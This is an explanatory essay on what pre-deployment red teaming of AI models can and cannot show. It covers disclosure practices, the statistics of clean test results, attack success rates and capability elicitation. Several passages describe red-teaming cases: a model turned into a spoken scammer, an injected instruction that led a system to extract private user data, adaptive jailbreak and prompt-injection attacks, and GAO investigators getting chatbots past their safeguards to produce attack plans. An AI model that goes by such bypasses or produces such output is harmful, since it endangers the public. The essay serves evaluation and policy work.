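# How much pre-deployment red teaming can show

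## What red teaming is, and Feffer and colleagues' critique of it

In AI, red teaming is a search for inputs or situations that lead a system to behave harmfully or reveal a dangerous ability. Developers do it before releasing a model, sometimes with outside testers, and companies and governments then cite the results as evidence of safety.

Red teaming is older than AI. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. In the RAND Corporation's Cold War simulations for the US government, the red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea into computer security in the 1980s by having independent teams attack classified systems to find weaknesses.

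AI red teams usually test one of two things. Some test a model's safeguards, the measures meant to prevent harmful use, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or filtering its inputs and outputs. For example, a tester might keep rewording a request for bomb-making instructions until the model complies. Other teams test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether the model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a network if it did not refuse.

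President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" and directed federal agencies to write guidelines for it. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025. In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) cite both the order and the European Union's AI Act as cases of policymakers demanding safety guarantees. The Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing, another name for red teaming. OpenAI reports in *strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent evaluations before deployment since GPT-4. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a 2026 pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. This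 pledge is looser than a duty to red team, since an auditor may do other things.

People use red-team results to support claims of very different strength. One transcript of a model writing working malware is enough to show that a failure exists. A claim that such failures occur in fewer than one attempt in a thousand is about a harm rate, the share of trials of a stated kind in which the system produces the harmful output. Supporting that claim requires a count of trials, and the trials have to resemble the use in question. A claim that a model is safe covers every route to serious harm, including routes that nobody tried.

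### Six exercises, 104 papers and a public consultation

In early 2024, a few months after the executive order, Michael Feffer, Anusha Sinha, Wesley Deng, Zachary Lipton and Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon University asked in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* whether anyone had defined red teaming well enough to base regulation on it. They began with six exercises that had left a public record: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on its language model Gopher, Anthropic's on Claude 1 and Claude 2, and an event at the hacker conference DEF CON where attendees attacked a range of models. For each exercise, they asked what counted as success, which version of the model the testers had, what access they had to it, who did the testing, and what happened afterwards. They also asked whether there was a threat model, meaning a statement of who might cause which harm, by what route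 and with what resources.

Feffer and colleagues also collected 104 research papers, mostly through searches for terms such as "red-teaming" and "jailbreak" (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards), and sorted them by type of risk and method of attack. They call a risk "dissentive" if people dispute its definition and seriousness, as with hate speech, and "consentive" if people agree that no properly working system should produce it in any context, as with leaks of private information.

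| Method of attack | Disputed harms | Agreed harms | Both | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write and judge the attacks by hand | 15 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| AI helps to write or judge the attacks | 23 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 42 |
| Automated search that alters a starting prompt | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Attack on a chosen part, such as an API or a training step | 19 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 28 |
| Total | 69 | 19 | 14 | 2 | 104 |

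About two thirds of the papers dealt only with disputed harms. Feffer and colleagues consider this a misallocation because it draws attention away from harms that nobody defends and has helped produce models that refuse innocent questions, such as where to buy a can of Coke. The proportion depends a lot on how they sorted the papers. They count bomb-making instructions as a disputed harm because some people would accept them in some contexts, and a reader who disagreed would reclassify a number of papers. Feffer and colleagues describe the two categories as ends of a spectrum.

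Finally, they used the comments that companies, advocacy groups and individuals sent to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) when it asked for advice on carrying out the executive order.

### What varied, and what went unreported

The six exercises had little in common beyond being called red teaming. Some developers ran a single round of testing, while others used early results to decide where to look next. Anthropic looked for national security risks in one exercise, but most of the threat models were much broader, along the lines of "find harmful behaviour". Developers hoped that a broad brief would lead testers to explore many kinds of harm, but crowdworkers, people hired online by the task, sometimes kept returning to the same kind because it was easy to get bad answers there.

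Time probably explains much of this. Crowdworkers had roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task, and attendees at the live event could complete only one task. In two of the cases, testing reportedly lasted six to seven months before release. The crowd could also reach models only through an API, the interface a developer offers to outside software, while experts sometimes got versions with the safeguards removed. So a developer can say "we red-teamed the model" after half a year of expert work or after many short sessions, and short sessions may miss a harm that takes days to draw out.

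Only three of the six cases came with published examples of the behaviour testers found. Anthropic released a full set of 38,961 attacks in one case. None of the six gave a complete account of what the work cost. Feffer and colleagues accept that developers have reasons not to publish findings, chiefly that a list of working attacks is useful to attackers, but they see much less reason to withhold costs. They also want developers to name the significant risks that their testers knowingly did not examine.

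Every exercise that Feffer and colleagues reviewed found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. The lack of blocked releases needs careful interpretation, because a search for public reports about well-known products is unlikely to find a model that a company quietly shelved, and because repairing a fault before release is a good outcome. But outsiders often could not tell whether a fault had been repaired. Developers of the publicly available models frequently gave no specifics about their fixes, and no standard existed for reporting whether a fix had worked. Feffer and colleagues add that, because of its conflicting interests, a company's own team may never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who might recommend it often have no power to make it happen.

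Academics who reported jailbreaks to developers also usually found that the flaws persisted. Feffer and colleagues describe one exception, an attack that made ChatGPT reveal training data. The researchers published their work 90 days after first telling OpenAI about the attack. OpenAI changed ChatGPT and its terms of use in response, but only after publication.

In their comments to NIST, even companies with long experience of red teaming asked for a clearer definition. Google complained that people often used the term as a "catch-all" for all kinds of safety testing. OpenAI, Mozilla and others wanted the agency to distinguish tests of a model from tests of the whole system around it, including its data infrastructure and user interface. The commenters disagreed about the role of outsiders. Google wanted external red teaming required only where it was necessary and technically feasible, and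 thought that many of the flaws found never needed to be made public. Civil society groups wanted outsiders involved from the start, and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, asked for teams that included experienced jailbreakers and people representative of the system's expected users.

### What "security theater" refers to

The paper's subtitle presents "silver bullet" and "security theater" as alternatives. Security theater means measures that make people feel safer without doing much to protect them. Feffer and colleagues' charge is narrower than the subtitle suggests. They write that attempts to answer every worry a regulator might have about a model with red teaming, as public documents define it, "verge on security theater". They do not apply the phrase to the testing itself, which they call necessary though perhaps insufficient, and they allow that companies may be red teaming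 effectively in private.

Feffer and colleagues call a related risk "approval-stamping". A developer can truthfully say that it red-teamed a model without disclosing what its testers looked for, what they found or what changed as a result. Without those details, the claim reassures people equally whether the exercise was thorough or perfunctory, so the developer has little reason to pay for a thorough one.

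As a remedy, Feffer and colleagues propose a set of questions for the organisers of red-teaming exercises. Before an exercise begins, the organisers should state which version of the model they are testing, which safeguards are in place, and which threat model and specific vulnerability they have chosen and why they chose it over others. They should also say what level of risk would be acceptable, what would count as success, and how they picked the team. The questions about the exercise itself cover the testers' instructions, tools and access to the model, and whether their time and computing power match those of a real adversary. Afterwards, the organisers should report what resources the exercise used, who may read the findings, how far the exercise met the criteria set beforehand, who is responsible for fixing the problems found, and how anyone will check that the fixes work.

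The questions about thresholds do the most to prevent rubber-stamping. A developer can fail the test if it names an acceptable level of risk in advance, rather than waiting for the results and choosing a level the model happens to meet. But the question bank has no scoring system, and a company could answer every question candidly and still have run a poor exercise. Feffer and colleagues present the bank as the start of a conversation and leave the rubrics to later work.

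Two of their concessions limit the critique. They saw only public material, so their complaint about missing structure applies only to what was disclosed. They also report that in all six cases red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Coming from critics, this is good evidence that red teaming is good at showing that failures exist.

### The practitioners' reply

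Practitioners tend to regard the looseness of red teaming as deliberate. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws eight lessons from the more than 80 operations that Microsoft's AI red team had carried out on over 100 products by October 2024. One is that red teaming "is not safety benchmarking". A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, so it can measure only harms that have already been defined. When a model gains a new ability, the resulting harms may not be in any dataset yet, so someone has to look for them.

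In one case, the team wanted to know whether a new language model could run scams. They told the model in a prompt that nobody would be harmed, described persuasion techniques, and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. This produced an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation. In another operation, the team used prompts in a less common language to discover a product's internal functions, planted an instruction that made the system write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. Testing the language model alone would probably not have found this route, because it ran through the surrounding software.

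Microsoft's account also addresses one of Feffer and colleagues' complaints. The team starts from a harm that could occur in the real world and works backwards to the ways an adversary might cause it. For each attack, it records the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. This amounts to a threat model. However, Microsoft is describing its own work through examples it chose, and its account cannot show how common this approach is elsewhere.

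On the larger question, the two sides are closer than their tone suggests. Testers who change tactics as they learn do not produce a sample from which anyone can readily calculate a harm rate. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and their eighth lesson is that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete". A developer can learn from the worst behaviour a team finds that the model can be at least that bad, but not how much worse it might be.

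Spelda and Stritecky argue that longer testing would not close the gap between what tests can deliver and the guarantees that policymakers want. Their argument comes from software engineering, where even a simple program has too many possible execution paths to test them all. An engineer who infers overall reliability from the tested paths has to assume something about how errors are distributed over the rest, and that distribution is unknown. Spelda and Stritecky argue that the same holds for a language model and its possible inputs. In their view, companies fill the gap with routines and announcements about responsible development. This charge is harsher than the one Feffer and colleagues make, since it would apply even to well-documented exercises if a company presented them as a guarantee.

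Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to start by asking whether a problem needs AI at all. Military red teams questioned plans and assumptions before anyone acted on them, whereas AI companies mostly attack a model they have already built. The proposal has merit as a way to avoid bad projects, but it would make red teaming even harder for a regulator to use as a pass-fail test.

### Outside access and reporting since 2024

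All six of Feffer and colleagues' exercises date from 2023 or earlier, and who gets access to models for testing has changed a great deal since then. Outsiders were already testing models in 2023. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, lists its assessments in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, starting with GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, and takes no payment for them. But outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this is too late because some of the gravest risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

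In October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team "employee-like access", in the words of Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. But Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

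OpenAI followed a month later. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate, among other things, whether training encourages models to subvert human control and whether OpenAI's tests would bring out such behaviour. Transluce has six weeks on site to review the scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

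These arrangements partly address the worry about rubber-stamping, because it is harder for a company to pass off a superficial exercise as a thorough one when outsiders have watched it and may publish. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also records OpenAI's agreement that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Feffer and colleagues had asked for much the same thing when they called for reports to name the risks that nobody had tested.

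The extent of the access is disputed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot looks much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly concludes that the company has fallen short of Altman's pledge, though he welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

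Anthropic's arrangement has already produced a report that shows how the publication terms work in practice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how much AI is speeding up the company's research, so it is not evidence about the quality of anyone's red teaming. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, on the ground that it could help other AI developers move faster, but METR had the right to disclose the redactions. Readers therefore know roughly what kind of important evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

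Feffer and colleagues' complaint about the reporting of numbers remained largely accurate for at least a year after they made it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reviewed nine public documents about leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Across all nine, she found only one measured outcome with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and its newest document dates from May 2025, so it cannot show whether the 2026 system cards (the safety reports that developers publish with their models) report harm rates more fully.

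Exact counts can still omit the important figure. In its model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that four of 328 test prompts had drawn a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but it reported the number of prompts rather than the number of harmful responses. Users receive individual responses, so the share that were harmful matters, and readers can't calculate it from the published figures. Kaur points out that Anthropic could have stated the unit of analysis and how similar the responses to each prompt were without extra effort.

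## What it means when testers find no failures

A clean result, meaning a test that found no failure of the kind sought, limits how common such failures can be. It doesn't rule them out, because the model might fail on the next input, whereas one reproduced failure proves that they exist.

Suppose a developer tests a model on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public set that researchers often use, and the model refuses every one. If the model's harm rate is p, the probability that it handles one request without failing is 1 − p, and the probability that it handles n independent requests without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer can rule out any harm rate that would have made a clean result very unlikely, say with a probability below 5%. The highest rate the developer can't rule out satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small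 p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on the harm rate is roughly 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur traces it to a 1983 article in the medical journal *JAMA* by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" For 520 prompts, the bound is about 0.57%, or one failure in 174. It is a 95% bound, meaning that if the true rate were above 0.57%, fewer than one such test in 20 would find no failures. This is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the true rate is lower.

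A model that fails once in 10,000 prompts has a 95% chance of passing the 520-prompt test (0.9999⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.949), but it would fail about 100 times over a million similar requests. A company might tolerate 100 insulting replies, but 100 usable sets of instructions for making a pathogen would be far more serious.

The same arithmetic applies to tests of dangerous capabilities. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat "the model cannot do this" as a hypothesis to test. The evaluator sets a threshold rate, runs independent trials, and checks whether there are few enough successes to conclude that the true rate is below the threshold. Applying this approach to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited negative findings were based on too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them.

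According to their paper, an evaluator who checks the evidence as it comes in and stops once there is enough can need up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. Testing for many capabilities at once requires more trials for each one. Suppose an evaluator checks 20 capabilities and wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly clearing any of them. The simplest correction allows each test only a 0.25% chance of error. The rule of three then becomes roughly a rule of six, and 520 clean trials per capability bound each rate at about 1.15%.

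### Common harms and rare ones

In her July 2026 paper, Kaur uses this arithmetic to defend benchmarks as well as criticise them. She calculates how often a model with a given harm rate would pass tests of various sizes without a failure. The largest of the eight test suites she examined has 2,100 items.

| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts | Prompts needed to bring the chance of passing to 5% |
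|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 299,572 |

Kaur uses the likelihood ratio to measure how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. This is the probability of the result if the model is unsafe, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 means it is strong evidence of safety.

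Suppose an unsafe model fails once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one fails half as often. The unsafe model has a 59% chance of passing the 520-prompt test, and the acceptable model has a 77% chance. The likelihood ratio is about 0.77, so a pass lowers the probability that a model is unsafe from 50% to about 44%. The same test is far more useful for a common harm. If the unsafe model fails once in 100 prompts and the acceptable one once in 200, the ratio is about 0.07, and the probability falls from 50% to about 7%.

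These figures depend on what failure rate counts as acceptable. Kaur uses half the rate because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. If "acceptable" instead meant a model that never fails, the ratio for the one-in-1,000 harm would be 0.59, and the probability would fall to 37%. No standard is stricter than never failing, so 520 clean prompts can never be strong evidence against a harm that rare.

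For common harms, a clean result can be stronger evidence than a failure. With 520 prompts and Kaur's comparison, this is true at harm rates above about 1.3 in 1,000. At a rate of one in 100, a tester would expect about five failures from the unsafe model, so seeing none would be surprising. Even a single failure would favour the acceptable model, because the tester would expect two or three failures from it. That failure would still prove that the model can produce the harmful output, but it would be poor evidence that it does so often.

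How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur imagines a regulator who starts from even odds that a model is unsafe and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator should insist on a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or lower. To distinguish a harm rate of one in 100 from half that rate, the regulator would need 915 prompts with no failures. For a rate of one in 10,000, the number rises to 92,097.

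Kaur assumes that no one could feasibly run more than 100,000 independent trials. Even 100,000 trials without a failure would not halve the odds for a harm rate below about 1.4 in 100,000. She does not claim that any particular kind of catastrophic misuse is that rare, because the true rates are disputed and mostly unmeasured. Where a harm may be that rare, she wants developers to stop enlarging the benchmark and rely on other kinds of evidence.

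### When one campaign is worth thousands of prompts

The discussion so far has assumed that the tester works through a fixed list. Red teams usually adapt as they go, and this counts in their favor under Kaur's framework, where a procedure's value depends on how much its results differ between unsafe and acceptable models.

If an expert campaign can draw the harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, failing to draw it out gives a likelihood ratio of 10% divided by 90%, or 0.11. That lowers a 50% probability that the model is unsafe to 10%. With fixed prompts, a tester comparing harm rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000 would need about 4,400 clean results to reach the same ratio. This is probably the best statistical argument for the kind of work that Microsoft's red team does, but Kaur chose the 90% and 10% as illustrations, not from measurements of any real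 team.

To justify a figure like 90%, a developer needs to try the same procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the fault. If the testers seldom find the fault in the control, their failure to find it in a new model is weak evidence that it is absent. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such controls but almost never report how often their testers find the faults in them. Results on a control can overstate the team's ability to find the fault in a new model if the new model, unlike the control, behaves differently when it detects a test.

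An expert who sends 100 messages, each informed by the reply to the last, has run one trial. A second trial would mean starting from scratch, with a different tester or at least with nothing carried over. A developer who counted every message as a separate trial would greatly overstate the evidence.

The 10% figure matters just as much. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would lower the probability only from 50% to 40%. If it succeeded equally often against both kinds, its failure would be no evidence. Red-team reports often give an attack success rate, the share of attacks judged to have worked. A high rate against an unsafe model shows little about a test's quality unless readers also know the rate against an acceptable model.

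### What attack success rates measure

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) trace problems with attack success rates to how many tries an attacker gets, which requests the testers choose, and who judges the answers.

Chouldechova and colleagues begin with a published comparison of two attacks on the same model, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first attack was given 392 responses to each request and needed only one to succeed, while the second was given a single response. An attack with just a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 independent tries 98% of the time. They then tested another model, one of the safest in a large study of jailbreaks, by repeating the plain harmful requests 50 times each with the randomness of the model's answers turned up. They got at least one success for 83% of the requests. The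 study's best jailbreak had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

Retries matter for safety as well as for comparing attacks. A harm rate measured from one response per request is the right figure for a user who asks once, but it understates the risk from someone who can ask the same question hundreds of times.

Some supposedly harmful requests are harmless, so a model can get a bad score on a set that includes them without doing anything wrong. One research set of 160 prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten prompts meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activities and thought that only one clearly would if the model complied.

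Most large tests use software to judge the answers, and its errors can make equally harmful models score differently. In one worked example, two systems each produce harmful output half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. With the first system, the judge more often mistakes harmless output for harmful, and with the second, it more often misses harmful output. On average, it labels 60% of the first system's output harmful and 46% of the second's.

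A judge's mistakes also weaken clean results. If the judge misses half of the harmful answers and flags nothing in 520 prompts, the upper bound on the true harm rate is about 1.15% rather than 0.57%. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming meant to find examples, since it involves no claim about rates.

### Similar prompts and unfamiliar users

The 0.57% bound assumes that the 520 trials are independent. Test trials often aren't, because test sets tend to contain many variations on a modest number of templates. If a model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse a close paraphrase, so the tester learns less from the second refusal than from the first.

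Survey statisticians routinely correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of similar items in a group and ρ is the correlation within the group. With 25 prompts per group and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts then carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the rule of three gives a bound of about 2%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modelling the groups directly when the correlation is substantial.

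Unrepresentative tests are harder to correct for. When testers find no failures, the result puts an upper limit on the harm rate for inputs like those they tried. Applying that limit to other kinds of use requires a further assumption about how the two are related. In principle, a model could pass every test and still fail on most real requests, if the failures all involved kinds of input that the testers rarely tried.

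Kaur compared two popular benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries that people had sent to chatbots. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This is only limited evidence against the benchmarks, because the real queries came mostly from ordinary users, and a test of resistance to attack should look different from ordinary conversation. A comparison with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

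Some researchers have tried to get round the sample-size problem by estimating how likely each query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, as well as checking whether each response passes or fails. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate these probabilities even when they are very small. They found that the largest probabilities in a sample grow predictably as the number of queries increases. They used this trend to forecast failures, including help with dangerous chemistry, across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

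*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes another approach. The researchers draw responses from an unsafe model, which often produces harmful ones, and weight each response by how likely the model under test is to give it. With 500 samples, they can estimate a harm probability of around one in 10,000 for a given query. At that probability, 500 responses sampled directly from the model under test would include no failures about 95% of the time.

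Both methods weaken the claim that testing cannot detect rare harms. Kaur's limits apply to counts of passes and failures, whereas these methods get more information from each query. But they still need representative inputs. An accurate estimate for one query does not help predict results for a very different query that nobody thought to include, and a forecast from a sample of queries holds only if future queries resemble the sample.

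### Stronger attackers and released chatbots

A direct way to check a clean result is to test again with stronger attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Attacker Moves Second* with 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that a model reads. The researchers, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the papers that introduced the defences had mostly reported success rates near zero.

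Nasr and colleagues measured success rates as low as 1% when they ran a benchmark's fixed attacks against two of the defences, but their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. They also held an online competition with over 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks on one of these defences and 178 on the other. The researchers checked the successes by hand, so errors by an automatic judge are unlikely to explain the difference.

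The original near-zero rates may have been accurate for the attacks that the defences' inventors had tried. Running more of the same attacks would have tightened the statistical bound without revealing the problem. The findings support only limited conclusions about commercial products. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could withstand a strong attacker, rather than what resources breaking it would take. They also tested each defence in isolation, whereas a company may combine several.

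In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, all of which were already on the market. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports that investigators obtained plans for an attack from each in under 12 hours. Two of the plans were for bombings meant to cause mass casualties, and two were for attacks on the electrical grid. The chatbots' safeguards responded in every case, for example by refusing or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques.

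GAO judged the plans viable after doing its own research and surveillance and consulting experts, though the plans had flaws. One put roads in the wrong place, and at another site investigators found high walls that would have made the targets hard to see (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*).

The tests show that all four products could fail in this way after release. They are much weaker evidence of how the products compare. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators assigned each chatbot at random to one of the two scenarios, ran each test once and did not disclose which chatbot had produced which plan. Still, four successes in four attempts are hard to attribute to luck. If such attempts worked only half the time on average, the chance of all four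 succeeding would be about 6% at most.

GAO's tests also do not show what the developers knew. The developers' own red teams may have missed these failures, or they may have found them before the companies released the products anyway, perhaps expecting other safeguards to limit the damage. The fault would lie in the testing in the first case and in the decision to release in the second. The companies' replies do not settle which happened. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content from an AI system, but said that it could not verify GAO's findings. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. All four companies told GAO that they had since improved their models and safeguards.

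It is also unclear how much the plans would help an attacker. GAO acknowledges that the information "wasn't new" but says the chatbots assembled it within hours rather than weeks or months. Saving that much time could matter a great deal to someone with little skill or patience. But all four tests used a chatbot, and to measure what the chatbots added, GAO would also have needed similar people to attempt the same planning with only a search engine and other public sources.

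## Whether testers draw out everything a model can do

A capability test sets only a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that fails a task may lack the ability, or the testers may have written a weak prompt, left out a tool, stopped after too few attempts or skipped further training that would have brought the ability out. Testers call the work of raising this lower bound elicitation.

Running more trials does not solve this problem. Three thousand failures in a row put an upper bound of about one in 1,000 on a model's success rate, but only with the prompt and tools that the testers gave it. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, argue that a claim about a model's abilities that omits these conditions is a claim about a test configuration. They cite METR's finding that changes in elicitation moved scores on some multi-step tasks much more than switching model versions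 did. Many researchers leave these conditions out. Gringras and Salahshoor reviewed academic papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem in writing before answering. Only 21% of the papers they could read in full disclosed whether the reasoning was switched on.

### The argument that no test can set an upper bound

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluations cannot set upper bounds on what a model can do. Nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation is complete. A model that fails any given test might still succeed with more training, better tools, or a way of using it that nobody has thought of yet. Models can also pick up skills from material in the prompt, so one that narrowly fails at every part of a dangerous task might manage the whole task once a user supplies the missing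 knowledge. Barnett and Thiergart think more thorough testing cannot fix this as long as testers infer abilities from behaviour.

Taken literally, this sets a standard that no empirical test could meet. Evidence comes in degrees, and a failure to find an ability is stronger evidence that the model lacks it if the same testers have found that ability in a positive control. Barnett and Thiergart leave some room for this by saying that a failed test is not strong evidence "on its own".

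Barnett and Thiergart also accept that the problem is more manageable for misuse, where testers only need to get more out of a model than any likely attacker would, not the most it could ever do. Testers can have advantages, such as a version of the model without refusal training, or permission to train it further on dangerous tasks. But these advantages last only while the model's weights, the numbers that define a trained model, stay secret. If the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, attackers can do whatever the testers did. Testers can probably outdo amateurs, but it is hard to judge whether they can outdo a government, because what governments can do is classified. Barnett and Thiergart thought the evaluations of 2024 fell well short of the standard even for misuse.

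Attackers also have more time than testers and can use tools that did not exist during testing. A finding that a model is too weak to help them can therefore become outdated even if the model does not change. A company can test the model again later, but it can withdraw the model only if it has not published the weights.

A misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, is a harder case because it might use abilities that no tester found. Testers would have to get as much out of the system as it could get out of itself, not just more than human attackers could. The logic is sound, but Barnett and Thiergart support it with hypothetical examples rather than observed cases. In one, a language model trained partly on genetic data spots biological threats that experts have missed.

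### How far better tools and more attempts can raise a score

There is plenty of evidence that testers can fail by accident to draw out what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart's main example dates from 2024, when Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that included finding and exploiting flaws in short programs. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% on the tests of buffer overflows, a flaw that lets overlong input overwrite a program's memory. Meta's researchers concluded that language models had some way to go before they would do well on such tests, and were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence in their current state.

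Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought Meta had made the tests unrealistically hard. Meta gave the model a program's whole source code and required it to answer without writing out its reasoning or trying anything out. Glazunov and Brand's system, Project Naptime, let a model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger, in up to 16 steps. With Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo scored 71% with one attempt at each test and 100% with ten.

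Retries alone would not have raised the score from 5% to 71%, since 20 attempts with Meta's prompt brought it only to 20%. Barnett and Thiergart describe the 5% and 71% as shares of vulnerabilities exploited, which is slightly off because the scores include partial credit. Correcting this makes their example stronger, because when Glazunov and Brand reran the buffer overflow tests with Meta's prompt, every solution they got was partial and earned half marks.

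Small changes in wording also affected scores. Meta's prompt did not say that the task was to exploit a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, rose from 26% to as much as 72% over 20 attempts. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they tested without that sentence, reached only 21% even with the new tools. Its low score could reflect a real limit of an older model, but they expected the sentence to help it too.

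Test scores can also be too high. On a second set of tests, which asked the model to crash a program, GPT-4 Turbo scored 16% in Meta's paper and 76% with Naptime and 20 attempts. Glazunov and Brand then found that some of the programs could be crashed in a much easier way than Meta had intended. With that shortcut removed, the score was 55%. A success shows only that the model can do what the task actually required. Glazunov and Brand also warned that solving isolated puzzles, each with a guaranteed flaw, was far from doing security research unaided.

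Those models are long out of date, but the effect persists in newer ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, examined 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. The researchers varied the limit on how many tokens, or word fragments, a model could process in one attempt at a task. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from the usual one million tokens to ten million improved scores by about 12 percentage points on average, though the gain varied widely between models and the test used only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raising it from 64,000 tokens to five million improved scores by about as much. Higher limits made almost no difference on a medical benchmark and a software engineering one.

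The hacking tests mostly ended before the models stopped improving. All ten models tested on 71 short hacking challenges were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. On a longer simulated attack, scored in 32 steps, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably because it could get no further and Claude Mythos Preview probably because it had already completed most of the steps.

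McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit more than one answer and counted a task as solved if any of them was right. This raised scores by 6 to 17 points on the five benchmarks where they measured it. Scoring this way is a fair measure of the risk from an attacker who can easily check whether a piece of malicious code works, but it overstates the risk from someone who has to choose among several answers without being able to test them.

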